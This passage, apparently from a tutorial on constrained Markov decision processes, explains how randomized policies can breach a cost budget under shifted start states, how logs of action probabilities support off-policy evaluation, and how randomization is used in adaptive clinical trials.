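An agent can also exceed its budget even though every draw is correct, because a stored probability doesn't adjust when the initial distribution changes. Suppose half of all episodes now start in $s_1$ and a quarter in each of the other states. The agent still takes the risk always in $s_1$ and half the time in $s_2$, so its expected cost is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 3 = 1.875.$$

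An auditor who checks only the coin finds a probability of exactly 1/2, as designed, and misses the breach. The auditor also has to compare the frequencies of the starting states with those the designer assumed. 738 episodes are enough to estimate any one of these frequencies to within 0.05.

Another way is to average the cost directly. Each episode's cost is between 0 and 3, so Hoeffding's inequality requires nine times as many observations as for a probability, or 6,640 episodes for an error of at most 0.05. This takes longer but also reveals errors in the costs or transitions that the designer assumed.

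Deterministic policies have the same weakness. The policy that takes the risk only in $s_1$ has a cost of exactly 1.5 under the new distribution, which is the whole budget, so it exceeds the budget if $s_1$ becomes any more common.

### Learning from recorded probabilities

Randomization also has benefits for an auditor. If the log records the probability $\sigma(a_i|s_i)$ of each action the agent took, we can estimate how a different policy $\pi$ would have performed without deploying it. For episodes with one decision, the estimate is

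$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\sigma(a_i|s_i)}\,r_i,$$

and the same formula with costs in place of rewards estimates the cost. Actions that $\pi$ would take more often than $\sigma$ receive more weight.

Suppose we want to use the logs to estimate the cost if the agent always took the risk in $s_2$. Half of the logged episodes in $s_2$ contain the risky action, so we give those a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 0. Episodes from $s_1$ and $s_3$ keep a weight of 1. The expected value of the estimated cost is then $1 + \tfrac16\cdot 2\cdot 3 = 2$, which is the true cost of that policy.

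The method fails for actions that the agent never takes. The optimal policy never takes the risk in $s_3$, so we can't use its log to estimate what would happen if it did. An agent that randomizes in fewer states is easier to predict, but its log lets us evaluate fewer alternatives. The policy with an entropy bonus of $\tau = 1$ takes the risk in $s_3$ about 11% of the time, so its log covers every alternative. However, each of those rare episodes has a weight of about 9, which makes the estimate less precise.

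In longer episodes, the weights multiply across steps. If an agent tosses a fair coin at each of ten steps, only one episode in 1,024 matches a given sequence of actions, and that episode has a weight of 1,024. Drawing a policy once for a whole deployment does not help, because the log then contains the actions of only one deterministic policy.

### Clinical trials

Randomization is standard practice in medical research for similar reasons. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) calls the randomized controlled trial the current gold standard for testing a treatment. If chance alone decides who receives the new treatment, the groups are comparable and the results are robust to trends over time. Without randomization, the new treatment would appear better than it is if healthier patients joined late in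 the trial and mostly received it.

Unpredictable assignments are useful in a clinical trial because doctors who could predict the next one might steer particular patients towards a treatment. The result might also change if patients could infer their group.

The disadvantage is that, if a trial assigns two treatments with equal probability, about half of the patients may receive the worse one. This matters more if the disease is severe. If it is also rare, the trial may include a large part of all patients, so fewer future patients could benefit from the results.

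Baas and colleagues use a CMDP to find a compromise. To maximize the expected number of successful treatments during the trial, their procedure adjusts the probabilities as results come in. The constraints can limit the probability of a false positive result and require enough power to detect a real difference. With only these two constraints, the procedure significantly outperformed an earlier method, and with other constraints it was slightly better.

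The designer can also set a minimum amount of randomness by requiring each patient's probability of receiving the standard treatment to lie between $1-p$ and $p$, for a chosen $p$ of at least 1/2. With $p = 0.9$, every patient has at least a 10% chance of each treatment, regardless of earlier results.

A budget provides no such minimum. The remaining budget determines the action probabilities in a few states, and one action may have probability 0.99 where researchers would like to try both equally often. An operator who also wants to learn from the log has to require a minimum probability for every action and accept a lower reward. In the three-start example, a minimum of 0.1 for each action in each state reduces the optimal reward from 4 to 3.83.
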